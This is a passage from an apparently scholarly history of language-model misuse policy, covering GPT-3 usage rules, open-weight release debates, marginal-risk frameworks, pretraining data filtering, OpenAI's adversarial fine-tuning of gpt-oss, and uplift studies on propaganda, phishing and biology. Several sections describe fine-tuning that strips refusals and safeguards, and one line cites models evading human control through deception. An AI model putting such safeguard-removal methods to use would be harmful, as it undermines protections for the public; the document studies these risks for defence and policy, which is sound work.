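Shevlane replied that governments or independent bodies could set the rules, as governments do when they ban shops from selling alcohol to children. He also doubted that publishing a model spreads power, because publication lets each person use the model but gives them no say in how others use it. Some tools, he argued, mainly help people who are already powerful. If everyone could buy handcuffs, the police would still be the ones making arrests, and an employee cannot use an AI surveillance system to monitor the boss.

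The handcuffs argument is persuasive for surveillance but weaker for a general writing tool, which could help a small newspaper as much as a government ministry. The proposal for outside rules is a better answer, but no such system existed yet, so customers had to trust OpenAI's judgment.

### The misuse OpenAI found

Researchers disagreed about which misuse to expect. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), which summarized a discussion of GPT-3, raised the question of whether to worry more about businesses generating cheap spam or governments generating persuasive disinformation. It also raised the question of how much cost and skill misuse would require compared with other ways of doing the same thing.

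Hosting GPT-3 let OpenAI see what people did with the model, as well as what they said on forums. It had lacked this evidence of use for GPT-2. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (March 2022) reported that the company had detected and stopped hundreds of people or groups trying to misuse GPT-3. OpenAI had designed its rules and detection mainly for misleading political content and for malware written with Codex, its programming model, but much of the misuse it found was of other kinds, including spam for dubious medical products and role-playing of racist fantasies. It had not anticipated some of these uses, and had not expected others to be so common.

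OpenAI had capped the length of GPT-3's answers because earlier propagandists had written long misleading articles by hand. When it tested longer answers with a small number of customers, it found that the caps had little effect on violations of its rules. It came to think that short posts amplifying misleading content might be the greater risk. OpenAI also admitted that it had responded slowly to some misuse for which it had no clear policy.

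The account does not show that disinformation was rare. A spammer who sends thousands of similar requests is easier to notice than a propagandist who asks for a few plausible articles and may look like a journalist. OpenAI published no statistics with the account, so outsiders could not tell what share of users had broken the rules or how often OpenAI had missed violations.

OpenAI knew even less about the net effect of benefits and harms, which it said it did not understand well. It had heard of large productivity gains from people who wrote advertising copy or summarized documents, and of new uses such as analyzing large collections of written feedback. It did find that some safeguards benefited customers directly, since limits on requests also helped them control their spending.

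### Common rules for developers

In June 2022, OpenAI, Cohere and AI21 Labs, which all sold access to language models, jointly published *Best practices for deploying language models*. They recommended that developers prohibit harmful uses such as spam and fraud, and enforce the prohibition with measures such as request limits, filters, approval of applications and monitoring for unusual activity. They also recommended that developers test their models, document known weaknesses, seek advice from people with varied backgrounds, publish what they learn about misuse, and allow workers who label disturbing text to decline a task.

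Anthropic, Google and Microsoft welcomed the recommendations, which gave them wider support than GPT-2's release rules had received. The recommendations were voluntary and set no minimum standard, so a company could claim to follow them whether its review was strict or cursory. Percy Liang, who directed a Stanford center for research on such models, supported them but wanted more voices from universities and the public, and said "the legitimacy of the process" mattered as well as the result. The companies that issued the recommendations hoped the principles would also be useful for openly published models, but request limits and monitoring work only with hosted access.

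### A taxonomy of risks

Developers also needed a fuller list of what could go wrong. Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021), in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, identified 21 risks. Most of the researchers worked at the AI company DeepMind. They published a shorter version as Weidinger, Uesato and colleagues (2022), in *Taxonomy of risks posed by language models*, which sorts the risks into six areas:

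- discrimination, hate speech and exclusion
- information hazards, such as leaks of private data
- misinformation that the user did not intend
- malicious uses
- harms from interaction, such as trusting a chatbot too much
- environmental and socioeconomic harms

Malicious uses are only one area of the taxonomy, which also covers harms that need no ill intent. These uses include disinformation, fraud and scams, code for cyberattacks or weapons, and illegitimate surveillance and censorship. Surveillance and censorship show dual use clearly, because the same ability to classify text can help a social network find hate speech or a government find its critics.

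Weidinger and colleagues marked each risk as "observed" or "anticipated". In 2021 they called all four malicious uses anticipated, but in 2022 they moved disinformation to observed, though the evidence had hardly changed. Both versions cite research in which readers had trouble recognizing generated fake news, and a student whose GPT-3 blog post reached first place on the website Hacker News. Both cases show that a model could produce deceptive text, but neither was a political disinformation campaign.

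Weidinger and colleagues proposed limiting access and monitoring use as the main remedy for malicious use. But monitoring often cannot reveal a user's purpose. For example, a comedy writer and a swindler might both request an email in a famous journalist's voice, and finding out why a user wants it could intrude on their privacy.

The 2021 version leaves out benefits and says that a full ethical evaluation would need a separate analysis of them. A developer could therefore use the taxonomy to check for neglected risks, but not to decide whether to release a model. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a review of many such taxonomies, uses this one as the starting point for its own classification, partly because other researchers had cited it often.

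### Judging measures against influence operations

Goldstein and colleagues studied influence operations in more depth and asked how to counter them. These operations are covert or deceptive attempts to sway an audience's opinions. The researchers, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, OpenAI and the Stanford Internet Observatory, drew on a 2021 workshop with 30 experts. They expected language models to attract more propagandists by lowering costs, allow new tactics such as personal conversations with chatbots, and make campaigns harder to discover, since investigators often find them by looking for copied text.

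Goldstein and colleagues identified four things that a propagandist who relies on a language model needs, and grouped possible countermeasures by which one each would remove.

| Stage | What the propagandist needs | Example of a measure | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building the model | A model that writes realistic text | Governments restrict access to AI chips | It may raise international tensions and hurt legitimate businesses |
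| Access | Reliable use of the model | Developers impose stricter usage rules | Developers must coordinate, and legitimate users may lose access |
| Spread | A way to distribute the text | Websites require proof that a person is posting | Determined operators can often defeat current tests |
| Belief | An audience open to influence | Schools and other institutions teach people to judge sources | People may also lose trust in accurate reporting |

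Goldstein and colleagues then judged each measure by whether it was technically possible, whether the relevant institutions could and would adopt it, what harm it might cause, and how much it would reduce the threat. They left the choice of measures to the institutions involved, without combining the answers into a score or recommending particular measures.

Stricter usage rules for hosted models cover most of the controls OpenAI placed on GPT-3. A developer might ask customers to state their purpose, admit only trusted institutions, limit how much text each customer can generate, or reject certain requests.

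The rules are clearly technically feasible, since several developers already had them. Wider adoption is harder because reviews cost money and drive away customers. Each developer therefore has a reason to be less strict than its competitors, and propagandists can go to the most lenient one. Goldstein and colleagues call this a collective action problem and suggest that industry standards or regulation might solve it. The rules could also do harm by giving a few companies more power and denying access to people with good uses for a model. They could substantially reduce propaganda, but only if no public model is as capable and as easy to use.

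The last condition does not make the rules useless whenever a public model exists. If a hosted model would save a propagandist an amount H and the best public model would save P, then blocking the hosted model costs the propagandist

H − P

Suppose a campaign spends $100,000 on writers, and the hosted model would save it $90,000 while a public model would save it $80,000. Refusing the campaign access to the hosted model then costs it $10,000, whereas it would cost $90,000 if there were no public model. The usage rules have the same drawbacks for honest customers either way, so they become harder to justify as public models catch up.

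A developer can protect its weights against theft without waiting for competitors, and Goldstein and colleagues saw no obvious harm in doing so. Training models to be more truthful might backfire by making their propaganda more persuasive, since effective propaganda often builds on true statements. Developers and social networks could work together to find propaganda campaigns that neither would find alone. A developer could store its model's outputs and check whether suspicious posts match them, but this would miss encrypted messages and posts on networks that refuse to cooperate. It would also mean keeping records of what honest customers wrote.

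### The limits of controlling one model

Developers could not control how people used other developers' models. In 2022 a researcher fine-tuned a publicly available model on posts from 4chan, a forum known for abusive content, and had it post there more than 30,000 times in three days. OpenAI's reviews, filters and account closures did not apply to that model. Many AI researchers signed a letter condemning the experiment.

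Hosting GPT-3 also limited misuse only as long as few others could afford to build a similar model. While Goldstein and colleagues were writing their report, other researchers estimated that training a model of GPT-3's quality would cost less than $500,000, between a third and a tenth of the earlier cost. A government or a medium-sized company could pay that and publish the weights.

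## Open weights and the question of added risk, 2022 to 2026

Yannic Kilcher's 4chan experiment of 2022 depended on an open-weight model, EleutherAI's GPT-J. He fine-tuned it and then shared his version, GPT-4chan, on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The site soon restricted downloads and later stopped them, but anyone who already had a copy could keep it.

Meta tried a more cautious release in early 2023, letting researchers download its LLaMA language models after they filled in a form and accepted a noncommercial license. The weights quickly leaked. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) reports that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, with concerns about how the company had released the models. In July 2023 Meta published Llama 2, which almost anyone could download and most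 companies could use commercially.

In 2019 OpenAI tried to judge how much harm each new version of GPT-2 would add beyond the previous one. By 2023 a developer deciding whether to release a model's weights also had to consider rival open models and hosted services, and researchers proposed several ways to make that decision.

### What changes when weights are public

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up the filters, monitoring and account closures that hosted access allows. A license may forbid harmful uses, but the developer can rarely enforce it and cannot recall the model. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report from the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, gives the example of Mixtral 8x7B, which the French company Mistral published over BitTorrent, a file-sharing network that no single party controls.

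Some control over open models remains after their release. The largest need more computing power than most people own, so many users rent it from data centers or from companies that host the models. These firms can sometimes notice abuse or respond to a legal demand. Closed models also have imperfect safeguards, so the difference in risk between open and closed release is smaller than it would be if those safeguards prevented all misuse.

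Open weights also have considerable benefits. A hospital can use an open model without sending patient records to another company. Researchers can repeat an experiment years later even if the developer has retired the model. Some research, such as simulating how people behave online, including how they insult each other, needs a model without safety filters. Programmers can adapt a model to a language its developer neglected and choose their own rules about acceptable answers.

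Open models also help small companies compete. Kapoor and colleagues estimate that training the Llama 2 models would have cost about $6 million at February 2024 cloud prices, which few of the businesses that use them could have afforded. When products are built on a variety of models, a flaw in one model does less damage because fewer products depend on it.

Kapoor and colleagues qualify several of these benefits. Researchers who have a model's weights but not its training data cannot trace where a bias came from. Publishing models does not change the fact that only a few companies make AI chips. A developer who cannot see how people use a model learns less about how to improve it. Some of the 25 authors worked for Meta, EleutherAI and Hugging Face, which had an interest in openness, while others came from universities and policy groups.

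### Solaiman's range of release options

Irene Solaiman, who led OpenAI's report on GPT-2 and later joined Hugging Face, argued that developers had more choices than open or closed release. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) described six levels of access.

| Level | What outsiders get | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | No access, though the developer may announce the model | DeepMind's Gopher |
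| Gradual or staged | More access over time | GPT-2 |
| Hosted | A website or app in which to type requests | ChatGPT |
| Cloud or API | A connection for their own programs, sometimes with fine-tuning | GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | The weights, but not everything used to make the model | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Fully open | Weights, training data, code and documentation | BLOOM, by the BigScience research group |

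As access to a model increases, outsiders can study it more thoroughly, but the developer has less control over misuse. Developers can also restrict hosted, API or downloadable access to approved users, though this works less well for downloads, as the LLaMA leak showed. The weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion also leaked in 2022, 12 days after its developer began offering hosted access.

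Solaiman found that large companies had mostly restricted their more powerful language models since GPT-2, while models with fewer than six billion parameters tended to be more open. She asked developers to consider who would gain power, who could audit the model, who would be responsible for harm and whose values would decide what to block, but she gave no rule for weighing these considerations. Her scale of release options mixes access with timing, since a developer could release a hosted model in stages, as OpenAI did with downloadable models.

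### The misuse-use trade-off

*Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) proposed a way to weigh a restriction's benefits against its drawbacks. It starts from the "misuse chain", the steps by which misuse causes harm. Someone obtains the necessary abilities, from AI and elsewhere, and misuses them. The misuse harms people, and others respond. Society can therefore limit access to the abilities, reduce the harm or punish those responsible.

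Anderljung and Hazell generally prefer measures late in the chain of misuse, because by then people know more about what someone has done. A request for ways to break into a network may come from a security tester, but a ransom note is less likely to have an innocent purpose. They see a stronger case for limiting access when later measures would fail, when the harm would be very large or when a limit would affect few honest users. Toxic chemicals meet the first two conditions, so they support controls on programs that can design such chemicals, along with checks on orders for chemical synthesis.

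Almost any measure that prevents misuse also prevents some legitimate use, which they call the misuse-use trade-off. They express it as the product of two ratios:

value ratio = (number of misuses / number of uses) × (average harm of a misuse / average benefit of a use)

targetedness ratio = (share of misuses affected / share of uses affected) × (average effect on those misuses / average effect on those uses)

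If the product is greater than 1, the measure prevents more harm than the benefit it destroys, leaving aside what it costs to operate.

Suppose, for illustration, that a model has one misuse for every 1,000 legitimate uses, and that a misuse does 200 times as much harm as a legitimate use does good. The value ratio is 0.2, so the model does more good than harm. A filter that blocks 80 percent of misuses and 2 percent of legitimate uses has a targetedness ratio of 40. The product of the two ratios is 8, which means the filter prevents eight times as much harm as the good it blocks. If the filter instead blocked 26 percent of misuses and 9 percent of legitimate uses, the rates of OpenAI's 2023 text detector, the product would be about 0.6, and the filter would do more harm than good.

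Withholding weights affects everyone who wanted them, so its targetedness depends on how much each group loses by switching to the next best alternative. Suppose honest users lose 10 percent of the benefit when they switch to a hosted version, while criminals, whom the host can monitor, lose 80 percent of their ability to do harm. The targetedness ratio is 8 and the product is 1.6, which favors withholding. If another developer has already published an equally good model, both groups can switch to it and might lose only 1 percent each, which lowers the ratio to 1 and the product to 0.2.

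These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones for any large model. As in 2019, harms and benefits have no common unit. But the calculation shows why a decision to publish depends so heavily on what other developers have already released.

### Six steps for measuring added risk

Kapoor and colleagues used a six-step test of marginal risk, the risk an open model adds beyond closed models and older tools such as web search. They used it to assess seven earlier studies of misuse, including a 2023 study of spear phishing by Julian Hazell, who also co-wrote the paper on the misuse chain.

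| Step | Applied to spear phishing | Did Hazell's study cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the threat | Criminals with little skill plan a campaign and have an open model write personal messages | Yes |
| Describe the risk without open models | Criminals already write such messages by hand or with other software | Partly |
| Describe existing defenses | Email services and operating systems filter suspicious messages, whoever wrote them | No |
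| Look for evidence of added risk | Compare how many frauds succeed with an open model and with the alternatives | No |
| Ask how easily defenses can adapt | Defenders can use language models to recognize fraud | Partly |
| State uncertainties and assumptions | Filters may or may not keep up, and writing may never have been the main cost | No |

Attackers already had good alternatives to open-weight models. Anderljung and Hazell describe a program from 2018 that wrote personalized phishing tweets much faster than a person could. In a small experiment, recipients clicked on its links about as often as on a person's. By 2023 a hosted model from OpenAI could write 750 words for a fifth of a cent.

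Suppose a criminal can send 20 personal messages a day by hand, 100 with a hosted model before its developer closes the account, and 500 with an open model. The open model adds 400 messages a day over the hosted one, and if filters stop 95 percent of them, 20 more reach an inbox. But if the hosted model's developer never noticed the abuse, the criminal could send 500 with either model, and the open model would add none. The added risk therefore depends on how well hosted safeguards work, which Kapoor and colleagues warn researchers not to take for granted.

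Hazell's study showed that language models could write convincing messages, but it could not show how much more fraud open models would cause. Kapoor and colleagues found gaps in six of the seven studies they assessed. They stressed that an incomplete study could not demonstrate added risk on its own, but was not necessarily wrong.

Kapoor and colleagues also applied the test and reached different answers for different harms. They found that open image models posed a considerable added risk of sexual images made without the subject's consent, because people could fine-tune the models to depict a particular person, run them on an ordinary laptop and share the result with others who had no skill. In early 2024, they judged the added risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low, because attackers already had such tools and defenders could use the same models to find and repair the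 flaws first. That judgment assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that improvements in models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defense.

The test doesn't weigh added risk against added benefit, and it covers only harms that someone has thought of. It also leaves open what a developer should do when evidence is missing. Kapoor and colleagues wanted critics of openness to produce better evidence. A more cautious person could reply that the developer should produce it, because nobody can undo a release.

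### When small risks accumulate

Open-weight releases that each add little risk can together add a lot. Suppose each new open model makes attackers 5 percent more productive than the one before. Ten releases would make them 63 percent more productive, although each developer could truthfully call its own contribution small. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues raised this problem in an OpenAI paper, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), and advised developers to consider the absolute level of risk as well as the increase from each release.

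The usual reply is that a developer can influence only its own release. If an equally capable model is already public, withholding another protects nobody and deprives honest users of its benefits. This is a good argument about a single release, but it doesn't help decide how far a whole series of releases should go. Shevlane and Dafoe faced the same difficulty in 2020, when they refused to take into account the possibility that another researcher would soon publish the same thing.

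Kapoor and colleagues offer a partial solution by allowing comparisons with more than one baseline. A developer can compare its model with current alternatives, while a government can compare the newest open models with those available on a fixed earlier date. The government would also have to account for better defenses, since an attack that worked in 2023 may fail in 2026.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) finds that most evaluations still do not systematically compare open models with existing tools and closed models. It also warns that a comparison on the day of release cannot establish how much harm a model will eventually cause, because people may later fine-tune it. For any open model that surpasses the best closed ones, the framework recommends the most thorough testing, outside audits and continued monitoring.

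### Adapting biology's rules

Grinbaum and Adomaitis proposed treating research on powerful language models as dual-use research of concern, a category that US biosecurity advisers had defined in 2007. They adapted biology's seven worrying outcomes to AI. For example, they replaced making a vaccine ineffective with outpacing the tools that check facts and recognize generated text. The outcome about changing which hosts a pathogen can infect became one about lowering costs so that more people could misuse a model.

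The AI versions of the categories are much less precise than the originals. A biosafety committee can ask whether a particular experiment is likely to make a virus more transmissible. Most of the AI versions describe language models in general, and Grinbaum and Adomaitis conclude that research on generative AI as a whole qualifies. A reviewer could not use the categories to tell which models need extra care.

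They recommend standard tests for deliberate abuse, independent human testers, and publishing the results alongside the model. They also call for better training data, watermarks, and rules that divide responsibility among developers, users, and companies that build on a model. They warn against excessive filtering because they think it would make the language of both models and users duller.

Enforcement would be difficult because biology's rules work mainly through government grants, while private companies pay for most large language models. Grinbaum and Adomaitis acknowledge this, and also the risk that strict rules would stop people from publishing models and burden less established researchers. They still think the dual-use label would have political value because it would show that governments recognize how much the technology matters.

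### The US definition and the decision to monitor

The US government adopted a narrower definition in October 2023, when President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110. The order defined a "dual-use foundation model" as an AI model that meets all of these conditions:

- It learned from broad data, generally through self-supervision, in which the data itself supplies the right answers, such as the next word of a text.
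- It has at least tens of billions of parameters.
- People can apply it in a wide range of contexts.
- It performs very well, or someone could easily modify it to perform very well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety.

The order gave three examples of such tasks: making it substantially easier for non-experts to design or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; enabling powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically; and evading human control through deception.

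A model could meet the definition even if its developer had added safeguards. This matters for open weights, since users can remove safeguards and add abilities by fine-tuning. The size requirement was easier to check, but size is a poor measure of danger. The requirement would have excluded GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion parameters, and would also exclude a small future model that could do what only large models could do in 2023.

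The order directed the Commerce Department to study open-weight models, and NTIA, an agency within the department, received 332 public comments. In July 2024 it concluded that the evidence was not enough to justify restricting such models or to rule out ever restricting them. It advised the government to collect evidence, judge it against agreed indicators, and be ready to limit access if the risks grew. Like Kapoor and colleagues, NTIA focused on marginal risk, partly to avoid treating open models more strictly than other systems that pose a similar risk.

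One of NTIA's indicators was how long open models take to match a new ability in closed models. If open models trail by six months, tests of a new closed model can give defenders roughly six months to prepare. One weakness of this plan, which NTIA admitted, is that evidence of danger might appear only after someone has developed or released the dangerous model. If the model's weights are already public, restrictions imposed then would protect only against later models.

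President Donald Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, so its definition no longer guides federal agencies. Some government testing of open models has continued. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026) is a joint American and British evaluation of one such model.

### Removing dangerous knowledge before training

Training an open-weight model to refuse harmful requests gives little lasting protection. Earlier safeguards of this kind usually failed within several hundred weight adjustments during hostile fine-tuning. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model would be harder to misuse if it had never learned the dangerous material.

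The researchers, from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. For some of the models, they first filtered out text related to biological threats. A program searched every document for a list of technical terms, and more than 90 percent contained too few of these to be flagged. In one version, the researchers discarded every flagged document. In another, they used a classifier to check the flagged documents in the last part of the training data and restored those it classified as harmless. This reduced the share removed from that part from about 9 to 5 percent. The filtering used less than 1 percent of the computing power that training required.

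The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on subjects other than biology. On a test of knowledge related to biological threats, they scored close to chance when they could not compare the possible answers. In an attempt to teach them the missing knowledge, they were fine-tuned for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. They withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with the best existing safeguards. Harmless fine-tuning, which quickly undid an existing safeguard, did not restore the missing knowledge.

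O'Brien and colleagues did not consider 10,000 training steps a large obstacle in absolute terms. The whole attack took about 17 hours on two advanced chips. They thought good training material might be harder to get, since even the fairly harmless collection they used came from a project that cost more than $200,000. Someone who already had such material would find the attack much easier.

A filtered model can also use dangerous information if someone supplies it in a document or through a search tool. Disrupting the model's processing of harmful subjects helped prevent this, but no combination of defenses withstood every attack. Filtering seems to work for precise facts but not for behavior such as writing abuse, which needs no special knowledge. The models were small and weak by the standards of 2025, and the test measured answers to questions, not the ability to carry out an experiment.

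Filtering can also hinder legitimate work, because a vaccine researcher may need the facts it removes. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a hosted service could leave the knowledge out of the model and let trusted users connect it to a separate database. The developer of an open model does not have this option, because they cannot control what users connect to the model.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

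In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Wallace and colleagues tried to make the larger gpt-oss model as dangerous as they could, whereas developers usually tested a model in the form they released, with its refusals in place. They imagined an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget of millions of dollars, but unable to build such a model from scratch.

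OpenAI researchers first trained gpt-oss to stop refusing unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero without reducing the model's abilities. They then trained one version on biology tasks with a web browser and another on cybersecurity exercises. They compared these versions with o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its threshold for high risk, and with three open models from China.

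The biology version improved considerably, but it still scored below o3 on all but one of OpenAI's biology tests, and experts remained better at finding errors in laboratory procedures. The biology version did somewhat better than the open models on several tests, so Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological risk. Training on cybersecurity made little difference, and none of the models could complete the simulated network attacks without hints.

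OpenAI had also cut the biology text in part of the training data by about half, with no substantial effect on gpt-oss's knowledge. A model may learn the same fact from the remaining half, so this result is compatible with that of O'Brien and colleagues, who tried to remove all the relevant documents.

Wallace and colleagues came much closer to measuring marginal risk than OpenAI had in 2019, but they compared the models' test scores, not what people could do with the models. They did not give the rival open models the same hostile training as gpt-oss, so they may have underestimated those models and overstated the risk gpt-oss would add. A better-equipped attacker might also get more out of gpt-oss than they did. OpenAI was also judging its own product, as it had in 2019. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models could eventually reach the high-risk threshold if progress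 continued, and thought safe releases would then need new methods.

### The gap in late 2026

A year later, open models had become much better at cybersecurity. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu, was the strongest open-weight model on the research group Epoch AI's index of cyber ability. Barry found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that it scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

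Anthropic reported a slightly shorter gap for building exploits, the programs that attackers use to take advantage of software flaws. In April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build complete exploits independently, and gave the model only to selected defenders. Five months later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, was also strong at building exploits and lacked meaningful safeguards. They expected it to help defenders too, but judged that it significantly increased what malicious users could do. Anthropic sells a competing product, but the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far.

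Kapoor and colleagues had assumed this kind of change would not happen when they judged the added risk from automated searches for flaws to be low. A six-month lag protects people only while closed models are still fairly harmless, or if defenders use the time to repair their software. Once closed models can build exploits, anyone may be able to do so six months later.

On November 20, 2026, John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, two Republican committee chairs in the US House of Representatives, published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open models. The House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026) summarizes the seven-month investigation that preceded the report, which examined Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor. The chairs found that businesses chose Chinese models because they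 were cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best American ones.

The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the select committee rejected the assumption that Chinese models remain safely six months behind in areas such as cybersecurity. They also warned that someone could remove an open model's safeguards for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. Their comparison with equipment from the Chinese company Huawei concerned dependence more than misuse. American carriers had bought the equipment because it was cheap, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion program to replace it.

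The report makes 12 recommendations, according to Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*. They include these measures:

- The United States should support its own open-weight models.
- Federal contractors should not use Chinese models for government work, and operators of critical infrastructure should not use them for sensitive functions.
- Companies should keep a list of the AI components in their products, and a common standard should show where models come from.
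- The government should test Chinese models systematically.

Congress was already considering a related bill to promote American open models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones, as The Star had reported in September (*Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*, 2026).

Most of these measures would affect which models American organizations use. They could reduce dependence on China and the risk of hidden flaws, but they would not stop a criminal from downloading GLM-5.3. Systematic testing would help more against misuse if it warned defenders early enough to act. An equally capable American open model would add little risk while GLM-5.3 is available, but a more capable one would also give attackers a better tool.

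## Experiments on how much models help people do harm, 2020 to 2026

Nobody measured how much time or expertise GPT-2 would save someone who meant harm. Researchers have since developed uplift studies, which compare people who use a model with similar people who do not.

### How an uplift study works

Researchers choose a task and recruit people who resemble a particular threat actor, such as amateurs with little training in biology. They assign each person at random to one of two groups. Both groups can usually search the internet, but only one can use the model. If a share m of the people with the model succeed, and a share c of the others, the uplift is either the difference or the ratio:

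m − c  or  m / c

A ratio alone gives little information about how many people would succeed. A rise from 1 to 2 percent and a rise from 40 to 80 percent both give a ratio of 2, but the first is an increase of 1 percentage point and the second is an increase of 40.

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a large Amazon trial on planning attacks with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In most of these fields, participants had to have passed a relevant college course but could not have completed a degree. The result applies only to people like them. A trained biologist might gain less from a model because she already knows more, or gain more because she asks better questions.

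The comparison group's tools matter just as much. Researchers have to block the AI-written answers that search engines now show. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, compares novices using its Beam model with novices using Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, to measure the marginal risk of releasing Beam. Anthropic instead measures uplift against the tools of 2023, so small increases from one model to the next don't go unnoticed.

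Many studies score written plans because researchers cannot let participants carry out an attack. In Amazon's trial, specialists who did not know which group had written a plan rated its accuracy, completeness and chance of success. Some participants used the model from the start, while others wrote a plan without it and revised the plan with it on another day. Nobody revised a plan without the model, so some of the improvement from revision may have come from the extra time.

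A small study can easily miss a large effect. Suppose that 10 percent of novices succeed at a task with the internet alone and 30 percent succeed with a model. With n people in each group, the standard error, which is the typical size of the chance variation in the measured difference, is

√[(0.1 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.7) / n]

With 10 people in each group, the standard error is about 17 percentage points, almost as large as the true difference of 20. A standard one-sided test would find a statistically significant difference only about one time in seven. With 100 people in each group, the standard error falls to about 5.5 points, and the test would detect the difference more than nine times in ten. When a small study finds no significant difference, the model may have no effect, or the study may have had too few participants to detect one.

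### Propaganda and persuasion

The Cornell study of 2019 examined whether readers found GPT-2's news stories credible. Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024), in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, tested whether GPT-3's articles made readers agree with a propagandist's claims. They took six real articles from covert campaigns that were probably aligned with Iran or Russia, and had GPT-3 write three articles on the topic of each. For each topic, they gave the model a sentence or two stating the original article's main point, and three unrelated propaganda articles to show the style.

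A December 2021 survey included 8,221 American adults. Each person rated the main claims of four articles without reading them, then read articles on two other topics and rated those articles' claims.

| What people read | Share who agreed with the claim |
|---|---|
| No article | 24.4% |
| The real propaganda | 47.4% |
| All 18 GPT-3 articles | 43.5% |
| The 16 GPT-3 articles that made the intended claim | 45.6% |
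| GPT-3 articles written from an improved prompt | 46.4% |
| The most persuasive of three articles on each topic, from an improved prompt | 52.7% |

The 52.7 percent figure is probably higher than a propagandist could achieve. The researchers chose the most persuasive articles using the same survey results, so some may have scored highest by chance. The other comparisons do not have this problem, and in them a little human editing was enough to make GPT-3's articles as persuasive as the real propaganda.

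Reading GPT-3's articles raised agreement by 19 percentage points over reading nothing, 4 points less than the campaigns' existing propaganda did. A campaign with competent writers would therefore have gained little persuasive power from GPT-3, but it would have saved time and money that it could spend on fake accounts and websites.

Kreps and colleagues found that generated stories about migrants barely changed readers' views on policy. Goldstein and colleagues instead asked about specific claims, such as whether Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the US border wall. People may accept a new claim more easily than they change a settled opinion. Goldstein and colleagues also measured the effect immediately, so they could not show whether it lasted or grew with repeated exposure.

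Short posts gave a similar result. Giovanni Spitale and colleagues showed 697 people true and false tweets by GPT-3 and by real Twitter users. According to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, participants could not tell which tweets GPT-3 had written. They were also slightly worse at recognizing false tweets by GPT-3 (a score of 0.89) than false tweets by people (0.92), a statistically significant difference.

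*Generative propaganda* provides a more natural test by comparing articles about the war in Ukraine that a real Russian-backed propaganda site published before and after it began using AI. Dolan (2025) reports that the site published much more after adopting AI, and that its articles remained as credible and persuasive to readers in a survey experiment. This supports the view that language models help propagandists mainly by lowering their costs.

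Chatbots can also argue with people individually. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had almost 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with 19 language models. Training a model to persuade, or prompting it to fill its answers with information, increased its persuasiveness more than tailoring its arguments to each person did. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. The participants had agreed to take part, whereas a propagandist would first have to get people to start a conversation and keep talking.

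Researchers can also test a model on simulated people, which is cheaper, but the results are harder to interpret. In September 2026, a version of Claude Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored high enough on a simulated influence campaign to suggest that it might be capable of harmful manipulation. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model calls the result inconclusive because the test had become too easy and the targets were not human.

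### Phishing

Fred Heiding and colleagues tested targeted phishing on 101 people in 2024. They used language models to search for public information about each person and write a message based on it. Twelve percent of people clicked a link in an ordinary phishing message, compared with 54 percent for both messages written by human experts and messages that AI produced without human help. When a person could correct the AI's work, 56 percent clicked.

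The large gap between ordinary and personalized messages is fairly convincing. The tie between AI and human experts is less certain, because each group had only about 25 people and the standard error of the difference was about 14 percentage points. People who click a link also may not hand over money or a password. Even so, the experiment supports the 2018 prediction by Brundage and colleagues that AI could automate spear phishing.

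These experiments support two of OpenAI's main worries about GPT-2, deceptive news and automated phishing, though mostly for later, stronger models. They offer less support for the fear that generated text would be unusually persuasive, since GPT-3 and the phishing models roughly matched what people could already write. They also did not test whether large amounts of dubious text make people distrust accurate news, as Kreps and McCain had feared.

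### Early studies of biological risk

When OpenAI announced GPT-2, it did not list biological weapons among the possible misuses. By 2024, the most extensive uplift studies were about these weapons, because models had learned a great deal of biology and even a small chance of a catastrophe could matter.

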